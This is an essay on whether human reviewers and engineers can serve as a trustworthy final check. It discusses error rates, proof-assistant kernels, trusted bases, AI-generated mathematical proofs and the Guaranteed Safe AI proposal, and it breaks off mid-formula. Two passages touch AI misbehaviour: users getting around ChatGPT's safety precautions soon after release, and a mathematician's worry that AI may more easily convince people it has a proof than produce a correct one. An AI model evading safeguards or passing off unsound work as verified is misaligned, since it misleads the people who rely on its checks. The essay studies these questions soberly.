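# Can humans be trusted as the last check? The reliability of engineers and reviewers who are themselves unverified

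## What is a terminal verifier, and what would make one trustworthy?

People who rely on software, mathematical proofs, laboratory results or company accounts usually receive them after someone else has checked them, and they rarely repeat the check. They trust the work because they trust the checker, and they trust the checker, if they consider the question at all, because of some further check, such as an exam she passed or an audit of her employer by another firm. People often argue that this chain of checks always ends with a person whose own reliability nobody has established, so everything that depends on it is less secure than it looks. The argument applies to any trade that depends on inspection, including the growing business of judging work that AI systems produce.

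Suppose an online shop changes the program that takes its payments. An automated test suite runs the new version on a few hundred sample orders and finds no failures. Passing means little if the tests check the wrong things, so an engineer reads the tests and approves them. Her manager, who has worked with her for years, releases the program because she approved the tests, without reading them himself. Nobody has measured how often she overlooks a bad test.

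This is a *chain of checks*, a series in which each check is trusted because another check supports it. A *verifier* is a person, program or procedure that decides whether a piece of work meets a stated requirement. The test suite and the engineer are both verifiers. The manager is not, because he examines nothing himself and acts on someone else's verdict. The engineer is the *terminal verifier*, the last verifier in the chain, whose verdict the others accept without a further check. If the manager had released the program on the test results alone, the test suite would have been the terminal verifier.

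### What a verdict can get wrong

A verifier checks work against a *specification*, the statement of what the work is supposed to do. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* reproduces the International Electrotechnical Vocabulary's definition of verification as confirmation, "through the provision of objective evidence", that the work fulfils specified requirements. Under this definition, a payment program can pass verification and still overcharge customers if its specification has the tax rule wrong. Verification can also leave the manager in the example with no objective evidence, only the engineer's word that she has seen some.

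To say that a verdict is wrong, one needs the *ground truth*, which is the correct answer known independently of the verifier being judged. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as an imaginary judge that always gives the right answer, and adds that nobody can know its answers except in the most trivial cases. Researchers therefore tend to use people instead. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares an automated fact-checker with two human annotators on 1,000 claims and reports 92.7% agreement. The disagreements are mainly over ambiguous or compound claims and claims for which the program had retrieved too little evidence. The annotators may well have been wrong about the ambiguous claims, but the comparison counts every disagreement as the program's error.

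Given a ground truth, we can describe a verifier with three rates. The *catch rate* is the share of real errors it detects, the *miss rate* is the share of real errors it lets through, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of sound work it wrongly rejects. A catch rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Less extreme reviewers also face a trade-off between catching errors and avoiding false alarms. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law article about rules that insert people into automated decisions, gives the example of someone examining skin photographs, who will typically flag more harmless spots when trying to catch more cancers.

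(Computer scientists often speak of "sound" and "complete" verifiers instead, and the words are treacherous. For Barr and colleagues a sound verifier accepts only correct work, i.e. it misses nothing. In TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, which comes from a project that collects test problems for theorem-proving programs, a sound verifier is one that raises no false alarms, and "complete" is the word for missing nothing.)

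Two reviewers with the same catch rate can still fail in different ways. *Random error* varies from one judgement to the next. Crootof and colleagues cite a finding that juvenile court judges passed harsher sentences, on average, in the week after the local university unexpectedly lost a football game. *Systematic error* recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question. It can come from a judge's prejudice or an engineer's habit of never checking how a program handles time zones. The difference determines whether a second reading helps. Suppose an engineer catches 60% of errors. If her misses are purely random, a fresh second reading catches 60% of the remaining errors, for 84% in total, but if they are purely systematic, it finds nothing new.

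### Three jobs inside "the human decides"

Organisations that use automated tools often reassure the public that a human makes the final decision. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who require this rarely say what they want the person to do, so nobody can assess whether the person does it well. They count nine possible purposes, including slowing a system down and preserving jobs. Whether a last check can be trusted depends on how well the person performs three tasks: detecting errors, deciding what counts as correct, and answering for the result.

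Catch rates and false alarm rates describe how well a verifier detects errors. Crootof and colleagues illustrate error detection with MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when the system acted alone, against 44% when a person reviewed the case. That appears to be a large improvement, though 44% is still dreadful and the people may have reviewed different kinds of cases. The 44% is the share of accusations that were false, not the false alarm rate, which also depends on how many honest claimants the agency left alone.

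Somebody also has to decide what counts as correct, such as whether the shop's discount applies before or after tax, and testing can't reveal the answer. Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of such information when automated methods can't supply it, because people know about unwritten expectations and norms. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a way of checking AI-produced research results in which the researcher states the claims and the conditions for accepting them before any tool runs. It argues that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim will appear free of problems, and only a person who knows what was meant will notice the error.

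*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary mathematics into a language that a proof-checking program can process. In rare cases, such as when the source contains a misprint, a human expert, but no AI agent, may mark a theorem "verified" even though it failed the system's check. The expert has this authority because she knows what the theorem was supposed to be. This does not imply that she is better than the program at finding a faulty step in a long proof.

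Barr and colleagues allow, as a philosophical possibility, that human judges could be perfectly correct, with correctness becoming a matter of human assessment. This is nearly right for the discount, since whatever rule the shop's owner chooses is the correct one, within the law. But the owner can be as wrong as anyone about whether the program follows that rule.

Answering for the result means accepting blame, liability or the duty to put things right. The Linux kernel documentation forbids AI agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies a contribution's legal origin. The human submitter must add it, review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a person would still have to answer for the result even if an automatic checker were flawless, because high-stakes fields require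 someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use.

But a person can be held responsible for a result they had little chance of preventing. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards. They also report that the notice showing which station controlled the steering was in type so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise warns of "scapegoating", because arrangements that include a human often fail for reasons outside that human's control.

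A sign-off rule can easily blur the jobs of taking responsibility for a change and catching its faults. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon, after a run of outages, planned to make senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied that it requires this, and said that only one of the incidents under discussion involved AI and none involved AI-written code. Under such a rule, the signature alone would give a company someone to hold responsible, but whether the rule reduced outages would depend on what the senior engineers caught.

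So a person may be essential for deciding what counts as correct and for answering for the result, but still be weak at detecting errors. People who argue for keeping a human as the last check often show that a human is needed for the first two roles, then assume that the human can also detect errors.

### What an approval is worth

Return to the engineer and suppose that she now reviews the shop's code changes directly. Let 10% of the changes that reach her be defective, let her catch 60% of the defective ones, and let her wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones. These are invented figures; real catch rates have to come from experiments. The manager wants to know how likely a change is to be defective, given that she approved it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. With *p* for the share of changes that are defective, *c* for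 the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

share of approved changes that are defective = *p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

This example uses 1,000 changes, of which 100 are defective and 900 are sound. The last column shows the results if the engineer actually catches only 20% of the defective ones.

| Per 1,000 changes | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective changes approved | 40 | 80 |
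| Sound changes approved | 855 | 855 |
| All approvals | 895 | 935 |
| Defective share of approvals | about 4.5% | about 8.6% |

Without review the share would be 10%, so the weaker engineer has removed very little of the risk, yet her signature looks the same on each change.

The manager couldn't tell the two engineers apart by counting rejections. The engineer who catches 60% of defects rejects 105 changes in 1,000, and the one who catches 20% rejects 65. But an engineer who catches 60% would also reject 65 if only about 2.7% of the changes they received were defective, and then only about 1.2% of the changes they approved would be bad. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly objects that when practitioners report how much AI-written code passes through human approval, the figure doesn't show how closely anyone read the code, how many defects escaped, or whether the approval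 step ever changed a verdict.

### Reliable, and known to be reliable

An engineer who catches 60% is just as useful whether or not anyone has measured her, but without a measurement her manager has no good grounds for acting on the 4.5% figure rather than the 8.6% one. If she turns out to be excellent, he has been lucky. An unmeasured terminal verifier may perform reliably, but it lacks the evidence other people would need to know that it does.

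Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, make the same distinction for computer programs. They treat achieving a level of dependability and gaining confidence that one has achieved it as separate problems, and report a common fear that engineers are building systems that nobody could show to meet their requirements, even if they did. They explain why by considering a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant average rate and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, the probability that the program survives another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). A thousand failure-free hours give a 50% chance of another thousand, and a 10% chance of another nine thousand. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, one would need to have already observed a billion, which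 is roughly 114,000 years.

A reviewer's clean record is weaker evidence still, because much of it reflects the quality of the work she reviews. Suppose the engineer's last ten approvals all turned out well. If 90% of changes are sound to begin with, a reviewer who approved everything unread would have the same record about 35% of the time. The engineer who catches 60% of defects would have it about 63% of the time. Ten clean approvals therefore favour the careful engineer over the one who reads nothing by less than two to one, and only if every defect would have come to light by now. The manager could ask a colleague to vouch for her instead, but then someone would have to vouch for the colleague, and so on, which philosophers call a regress.

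### How good is good enough

A verifier is trustworthy if there are good grounds for thinking it reliable enough for a given use. How reliable is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives the requirement for the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor as no more than one failure in a thousand demands. For aircraft flight control, it mentions one in a billion per flight hour. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini calculate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The requirement also depends on what the system replaces. They point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because surgery performed by people is itself quite prone to failure.

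Those requirements apply to finished systems. The share of defects a reviewer must catch to meet them depends on how many of the incoming changes are defective. If the shop will tolerate defects in 1% of approved changes, and 10% of incoming changes are defective, its engineer has to catch about 91% of them. If only 2% are defective, she has to catch about 53% (both figures keep the 5% false alarm rate). An engineer who catches 60% would therefore be good enough only in the second case. For a shop that can reverse a bad change within minutes, the 1% limit may be needlessly strict.

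Rules that call for human review often set no such threshold. European law gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of the review. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors therefore seems to satisfy that right as much as one who catches 60%.

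## Does every chain of checks end in human judgement?

The argument that everything rests on an unverified person has several steps:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if there are grounds for trusting the verifier who gave it.
2. Those grounds always come from a further check.
3. No chain of checks goes on for ever, so every chain has a terminal verifier.
4. The terminal verifier is always a person, or a few people.
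5. Nobody has established how reliable those people are.

If all this is right, whatever depends on the chain is only as secure as the judgement of people whose reliability is unknown.

Few would dispute that a verdict needs a verifier one has grounds to trust, but those grounds may not have to come from a further check. An engineer's record gives her manager some evidence of her reliability, though weak, even if nobody has certified her. Chains of checks have to stop somewhere, if only because people run out of time. Whether the last check needs grounds of its own is an old question, which David Hume raised as a challenge to human reasoning in general. In some trades nobody has established how reliable the last person is, but an employer can often find out by running a test.

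Programs now check proofs that nobody has read from end to end, which seems to count against the claim that the last verifier is always a person. The claim also doesn't specify how much that person has to get right. A chain can end with an engineer who must find any error in 5,000 lines of code, or with one who has the far easier job of confirming that a single sentence means what the customer wanted.

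### Inside a machine-checked proof

Suppose the online shop goes beyond tests and asks for a mathematical proof that its payment program never charges a customer more than the listed price. Someone writes the proof in a *proof assistant*, a program such as Lean or HOL Light that accepts mathematics only in a formal language and checks every step against fixed rules. The proof may run to thousands of lines. It hardly matters whether its author is an expert, a careless student or an AI system, because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow.

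Most of a proof assistant is software that helps people find proofs, and this software is large and has bugs. A much smaller part, the *kernel*, checks each step and rejects invalid ones, so a bug in the search software can waste the user's time but can't get a false theorem accepted. HOL Light's kernel is roughly 400 lines long, which a patient programmer can read in a day. This design follows the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work on one of the earliest proof-checking systems in the 1960s. A system meets the criterion if it produces proofs that can be verified by a separate checker small enough for a person to inspect. Anyone who distrusts the supplied kernel can write another, as several programmers have done for Lean, and a false proof would then have to get past both.

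There is a good case that the chain ends in a program small enough to trust, but someone had to read its 400 lines, and giving that job to another program doesn't remove the need for trust. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it in 2006 to verify a model of its own kernel. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison had to add an assumption to the system doing the proving or prove the result for a weakened version of the kernel's logic. His work is good evidence against slips in the kernel, but anyone who seriously doubted HOL Light would also doubt the strengthened version.

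The kernel also depends on a compiler to translate its source code into machine instructions, an operating system to load them and a processor to carry them out. These belong to the *trusted base*, the parts of a checking system that must work correctly for its verdicts to be reliable but that the system itself does not check. Accidental faults do occur in these parts. In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions. But to do damage, a fault would have to make the kernel accept a proof it should reject, and rerunning the check on a different machine would probably expose the error.

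Sabotage is harder to rule out. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, argued in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that inspecting a program's source code cannot establish that the program is safe, because a corrupted compiler or other underlying tool can add behaviour that is not in the source. The same worry applies to every layer further down. Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Running the check with compilers from unconnected suppliers makes successful sabotage much less likely, but deciding whether the suppliers are unconnected still requires a judgement about people.

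### The statement at the top

The kernel checks only that the proof proves a particular formal statement. A program that charges everybody nothing never charges more than the listed price, so the shop could receive a valid proof about a program that would bankrupt it. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a theorem that no customer's total is ever negative might hold only because the definition rules out negative totals. Someone has to read the statement, with every definition and assumption it uses, and accept that it means what the shop intended.

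People can easily misjudge what a computer has checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Lean's kernel could not have detected the mismatch, because it does not compare Lean code with English prose. A mathematician who read the paper believing that a computer had checked its argument would have been mistaken.

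A person need not be the last to check that a proof's steps follow, provided one accepts the proof checker's kernel and everything it depends on. But a person is still the last to check whether the theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

### Two objections to proving programs correct

Long before Lean, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that advocates of program verification misunderstood why people believe proofs. They wrote that when a theorem matters, colleagues read the proof, lecture on it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. They argued that proofs about programs would never go through this process, because they are long, dull and specific to one program, so nobody would want to read them. Nor did they accept a computer's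 report that a program had passed as a substitute.

For De Millo and his colleagues, the chain ends in a community of people checking over many years, which is much more reassuring than a single referee. Such a community can still miss an error for a long time. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem for maps stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and his colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read proofs about programs. This matters less than they expected for the individual steps, which a small proof-checking kernel can check, but it matters as much as ever for specifications, which also need readers.

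The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof concerns an abstract object while a running program is a physical process, so people can learn only from experience whether a given machine behaves as the abstract description requires. Computer scientists who worked on verification replied angrily, some because they thought nobody in the field had ever claimed otherwise.

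For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three programs that come with machine-checked proofs. The programs, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, coordinate groups of computers over a network. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the parts that carry out the proved protocols. Most were where proved code meets unproved code, such as the routines that handle files and network messages, and the others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

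These were research systems, and finding no bugs in the proved parts doesn't show that there are none. Still, the pattern favours proof, which worked where people had applied it. The 16 errors were in the unproved trusted base, and ordinary tests that Fonseca and colleagues built for it detected 13 of them.

### A proof that twelve referees could not finish

Mathematics also has an example of a check that moved from people to machines. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which greengrocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, headed by Gábor Fejes Tóth. After several years he reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct, but could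 not certify all of it and had no energy to continue. The journal published the proof in 2005.

The 99% is hard to interpret because there was no record of how often the panel had been right when it said "99%" about such proofs. Hales was dissatisfied, and in 2003 he started a project to formalise the proof. He and 21 collaborators finished it in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle.

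The referees were right about the theorem. The formal proof still relies on people, but it leaves them much less to check. A sceptic has to read the formal statement of the conjecture and its definitions, trust two proof assistants, and check that a result proved in Isabelle matches the one that the HOL Light proof assumes. She no longer has to follow hundreds of pages and audit the calculations behind them.

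### Nine experts and an AI proof

Experts also checked an AI-generated proof without a formal version to rely on. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points in the plane. The question, which dates from 1946, is how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ such pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number. The company said that external mathematicians had checked the proof.

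They could not do so by plotting points and counting, so somebody had to follow the reasoning. In the mathematicians' published version, δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the extra factor *n*ᵟ reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. One of them, Will Sawin, later improved δ to 0.014, but *n* must still be around 3 × 10²¹ for the factor to reach 2.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter proof than the original, followed by individual comments that are unusually frank about who could check what. Daniel Litt writes that two OpenAI researchers asked him to check the original proof because he knew some of the number theory involved, and that he soon convinced himself it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, but that he would have recommended the paper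 to the *Annals* without hesitation if a human had written it and the journal had wanted a quick opinion. His confidence seems to rest partly on colleagues who understood the details.

Nobody has measured how often any of the nine miss an error in a proof like this, but they reworked this one as well as approving it. Sawin saw that the construction could use a single prime number where the model had used several, and the group replaced one family of number systems with another that was easier to handle. Many of the techniques were already in the literature. A faulty argument is less likely to survive when experts take it apart and rebuild it by a slightly different route than when they read it once. This resembles the process De Millo and his colleagues described, although it usually takes longer.

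The proof's short length also helped. Victor Wang notes that the complete argument fits in a few pages for readers with graduate training, and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that this success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. She expects that in many cases it will be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not sufficiently prepared. If she is right, a referee's long experience with human mistakes may be a poor guide to how many AI mistakes they would catch.

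### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, by an unreleased model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI said some of the results without a formal proof could contain issues, and that it promised to fix them quickly and publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public.

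OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within 24 hours of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen other texts. The seventeen withdrawn or revised manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because it counts only errors already found. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which are more than half of the total.

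OpenAI took a firmer line in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers a smaller set of results that its staff had helped to formalise. The company took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the Lean proofs, although a model generated the mathematical arguments. A Lean proof reduces what OpenAI has to vouch for from every step of the argument to mainly the formal statement and its match with the paper.

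The social process that De Millo and his colleagues described has trouble even starting on material like this, which arrives faster than anyone can read it. In Superinteressante's *"Matematicalipse"?*, a mathematician at Monash University argues that mathematicians have settled what is true by consensus for centuries, and that the community's assessment will be the real test of these results. De Millo and his colleagues had worried about proofs that nobody would want to read, but she reports that a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it incomprehensible.

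Later that month OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain logical puzzles. It published a Lean version with the text, but according to Inc. Russia, three specialists have yet to check the result, including two who helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof of a third claim, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee would like to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Outsiders cannot examine the proof themselves, so for now they have to rely on the committee's judgement.

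### The world as the last check

On one view, people are never quite the last check on anything with consequences, because events can prove them wrong, as when a bridge collapses after its reviewers approved it. A profession that learns from events can therefore become reliable without anyone having certified its reviewers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade. It credits the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. Collapses contributed to that understanding. After the Tay Bridge fell in a gale in 1879, for example, British engineers made proper allowance for wind.

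Nobody needs to vouch for the collapse of a bridge, which is a strong reply to the claim that grounds for trust always come from a further check. But such evidence can come too late, and people can misread it. In August 1907, men building the Quebec Bridge found that some of its main steel members were bending. Engineers at the construction company had evidence of the weakness for weeks but explained it away, maintaining that the bends dated from before installation. Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer in New York, eventually telegraphed the company to put no more load on the bridge, but it fell that afternoon and killed 75 workers.

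People can misread success as well. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore stood for 47 years before it collapsed in 2024, when a container ship lost power and struck one of its piers, killing six people. Its long record was good evidence that it could carry traffic but very little evidence that it could survive a collision with a ship that size. Many errors are much harder to notice than a fallen bridge. If the shop's program overcharges one customer in 10,000 by a few pence, the shop may never find out.

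### Can proof arrive before the accident?

Dalrymple and colleagues do not want to wait for accidents to expose flaws in dangerous AI systems, and they doubt that testing can do so instead. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Their proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* supplies either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either result holds relative to the world model.

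The program that checks such a proof could in principle be as small as HOL Light's kernel, but the rest of the trusted base would be enormous. Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the proposal would ideally leave to collective deliberation. Someone also has to judge whether the model includes every future effect that matters for safety, and whether the formal definition of harm is a good one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally.

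The critic Andrew Dickson argues, much as Fetzer does, that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about a model of the world covers at best a rough approximation of the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Dickson thinks the most serious AI threats are much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body, but in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered only 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.

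Defenders reply that Dickson has made the task harder than it needs to be. Proving that a DNA-synthesis machine cannot produce the pathogens on a list does not require simulating a human body, though someone has to draw up the list. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, points out that engineers already use rules, equations and tables to build bridges that last for generations. They could write these rules in Lean and require a proof that any AI-designed bridge obeys them. Anyone could then check the proof without trusting an expert. He accepts that proof cannot prevent physical failures, but thinks it can put a limit on their probability and reduce the damage.

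This reply only partly answers Dickson's objection, because a proof that a bridge obeys the rules shows that the bridge is safe only if the rules are adequate. The rules have worked very well for engineers who wanted their bridges to stand, but a designer who wanted a bridge to obey every rule and still collapse could probably find a way. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would not withstand powerful adversaries, and wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. People would still have to decide which adversaries belong in that class, and the proof would not protect against any they left out.

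## If the last checker is unchecked, does all trust collapse?

The manager of the online shop might defend his trust in the engineer by naming a colleague who vouches for her. A sceptic can then ask who vouches for the colleague. This regress can go only three ways. The answers may continue forever, which no real chain of checks does. They may go in a circle, for example if the colleague owes his reputation to the engineer. Or they may stop at somebody for whom the manager has no answer. None of these seems like a good reason to trust the program. Philosophers call this problem the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

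Each of the three has its defenders. Infinitists think that an endless supply of reasons can support a belief, and coherentists think that beliefs can support one another, as the answers in a crossword do. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs. If the light comes on for a moment in a dark room and you see a white bed, the sight of it gives you good grounds for believing that there is a bed. This is the most promising reply for the manager, since a chain of checks could then stop without stopping arbitrarily, although an engineer's verdict on 5,000 lines of code is not much like seeing a bed.

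### Which comes first, the method or the results?

The manager might try to compare the engineer's verdicts with the truth. For that he needs a reliable way to tell sound changes from defective ones, but to test whether a method is reliable, he must already know which of some changes are sound. This is the *problem of the criterion*, which goes back to the sceptics of ancient Greece. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* states it as two claims. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable, and we can know that the source is reliable only if we first know that some of its beliefs are true. A second source doesn't help, because the same two claims apply to it, and we eventually run out of sources.

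The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished two ways of breaking the circle. A *methodist* chooses a method first and accepts whatever results it gives, while a *particularist* starts from particular truths and judges methods by whether they get those right. The particularist's approach works better in the shop, where anyone can see that a £20 order should not produce a £200 charge. But such obvious cases are easy to judge, and an engineer who catches every tenfold overcharge may still miss the subtle rounding errors that the shop employs her to find.

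### Hume's vanishing probability

A sceptic can also grant the engineer a good deal of confidence at the start and argue that it must disappear. David Hume makes this argument in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The rules of mathematics are certain, he writes, but people make mistakes in applying them, so anyone who finishes a calculation should adjust their confidence for how often they have gone wrong before. The adjustment is another judgement by the same fallible person, so it needs adjusting too. Each adjustment reduces their confidence further, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

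Most readers who put Hume's argument into numbers take him to be multiplying probabilities. Suppose the engineer is 95% sure that the program is right, 95% sure that she judged this properly, and so on for each further judgment. The product falls below a half after 14 levels and below 1% after 90.

Hume did not expect anyone to give up their beliefs. He thought nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after the second adjustment or so the reasoning becomes too strained to affect us. He said he could find no error in the argument, and took its failure to move us as evidence that belief is more a matter of feeling than reasoning. But the manager may be unable to help trusting the engineer and still have no reason to think her reliable.

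If the engineer ended up assigning zero probability to the program being right, she would have to be certain that it was wrong. This is odd, because she could then apply the same argument to that belief and become certain that the program was right. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, reads Hume more charitably. On the scale Hume seems to have used, zero means having no opinion either way, which we would now call 50%, and −1 means certainty that something is false. The engineer then ends up with no view about the program, which is what a sceptic wants.

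### Reid's reply

Thomas Reid, in *Reasoning* (1785, modernised 2006), imagines going over one of Euclid's proofs several times. Neither he nor anyone else who has examined it finds an error, so he judges it correct. He then considers how likely he is to have been misled, and decides it is very unlikely. According to Hume, this second judgement must weaken the first, because it is only probable. Reid thinks it obviously strengthens the first, just as a witness's testimony becomes more credible when an inquiry into his character finds nothing against him.

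Reid adds that sensible people allow for their own fallibility from the start, and allow more for a long and intricate question than for a short one. Lowering their confidence again for fallibility would count the same doubt twice. Whether the engineer should lower her 95% therefore depends on how she arrived at it. If she based it only on how convincing the code looked, she should lower it once she remembers her past mistakes, and Reid would agree. If she already allowed for those mistakes, a favourable review of her own judgement gives her no reason to lower it.

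He also points out that, even if every adjustment must be downward, infinitely many reductions can have a finite total when each is a fixed fraction of the one before. But a finite loss can still use up all the initial confidence, so we would need to know how quickly the reductions shrink.

Reid concedes that no argument can win over a sceptic who doubts that human reasoning works even when people use it properly, because any argument would rely on reasoning. He thinks we have to take the trustworthiness of our faculties for granted.

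### Must the doubts continue?

Millican thinks Hume was wrong to suppose that reason obliges anyone to keep adding levels. He imagines solving a quadratic equation when a wrong answer would lose him $1,000 and he can buy insurance against the loss. If he has solved 95% of such equations correctly in the past, the insurance is worth $50. If he has also found that he tends to overestimate his accuracy by three percentage points, 92% is a better figure and the insurance is worth $80, but he has no reason to change his answer to the equation. To go up another level he would need a record of how well he corrects his estimates, which hardly anybody keeps, and above that he would soon be guessing. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, and Millican suspects that Hume saw the problem when he tried to work through an example.

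Hume's defenders reply that stopping at any particular level is arbitrary when the judgement made there is as fallible as the rest. The missing record is a reason to be less sure of the 92%, but doubt about an estimate should lower it only if there is some reason to think the estimate is too high. If Millican's true accuracy is equally likely to be 89% or 95%, the chance that his answer is right is still 92%, the average of the two.

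### What the multiplication leaves out

The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg found a mistake in the multiplication. In their example, a mathematician called Maurice adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Multiplying his doubts together leaves out the chance that he calculated badly but still reached the right total, perhaps because two slips cancelled out. The shop's engineer often has this sort of luck. Even when she reviews a change badly, she is usually right to approve it, because most of the changes she receives are sound.

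A correct calculation has to include both possibilities. Let *a* be the probability that the work is right if its checker is reliable, and *b* the probability that it is right if its checker is unreliable. If the checker is reliable with probability *q*, the work is right with probability *aq* + *b*(1 − *q*), which is the same as *b* + (*a* − *b*)*q*. But *q* depends in turn on whether whoever assessed the checker is reliable, so the same formula applies one level up. To keep things simple, let *a* and *b* be the same at every level. Write *P*(0) for the probability that the last person in the chain is reliable, and *P*(*n*) for the probability that things are in order *n* links away from her. Then:

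*P*(*n*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*P*(*n* − 1)

Take *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.5, and let the last person be certainly reliable, so that *P*(0) = 1. With one link the work is right with probability 0.9, with two links 0.86, and with three 0.844. The numbers keep falling, but they level off well above zero. At the level *L* where they settle, another link makes no difference, so:
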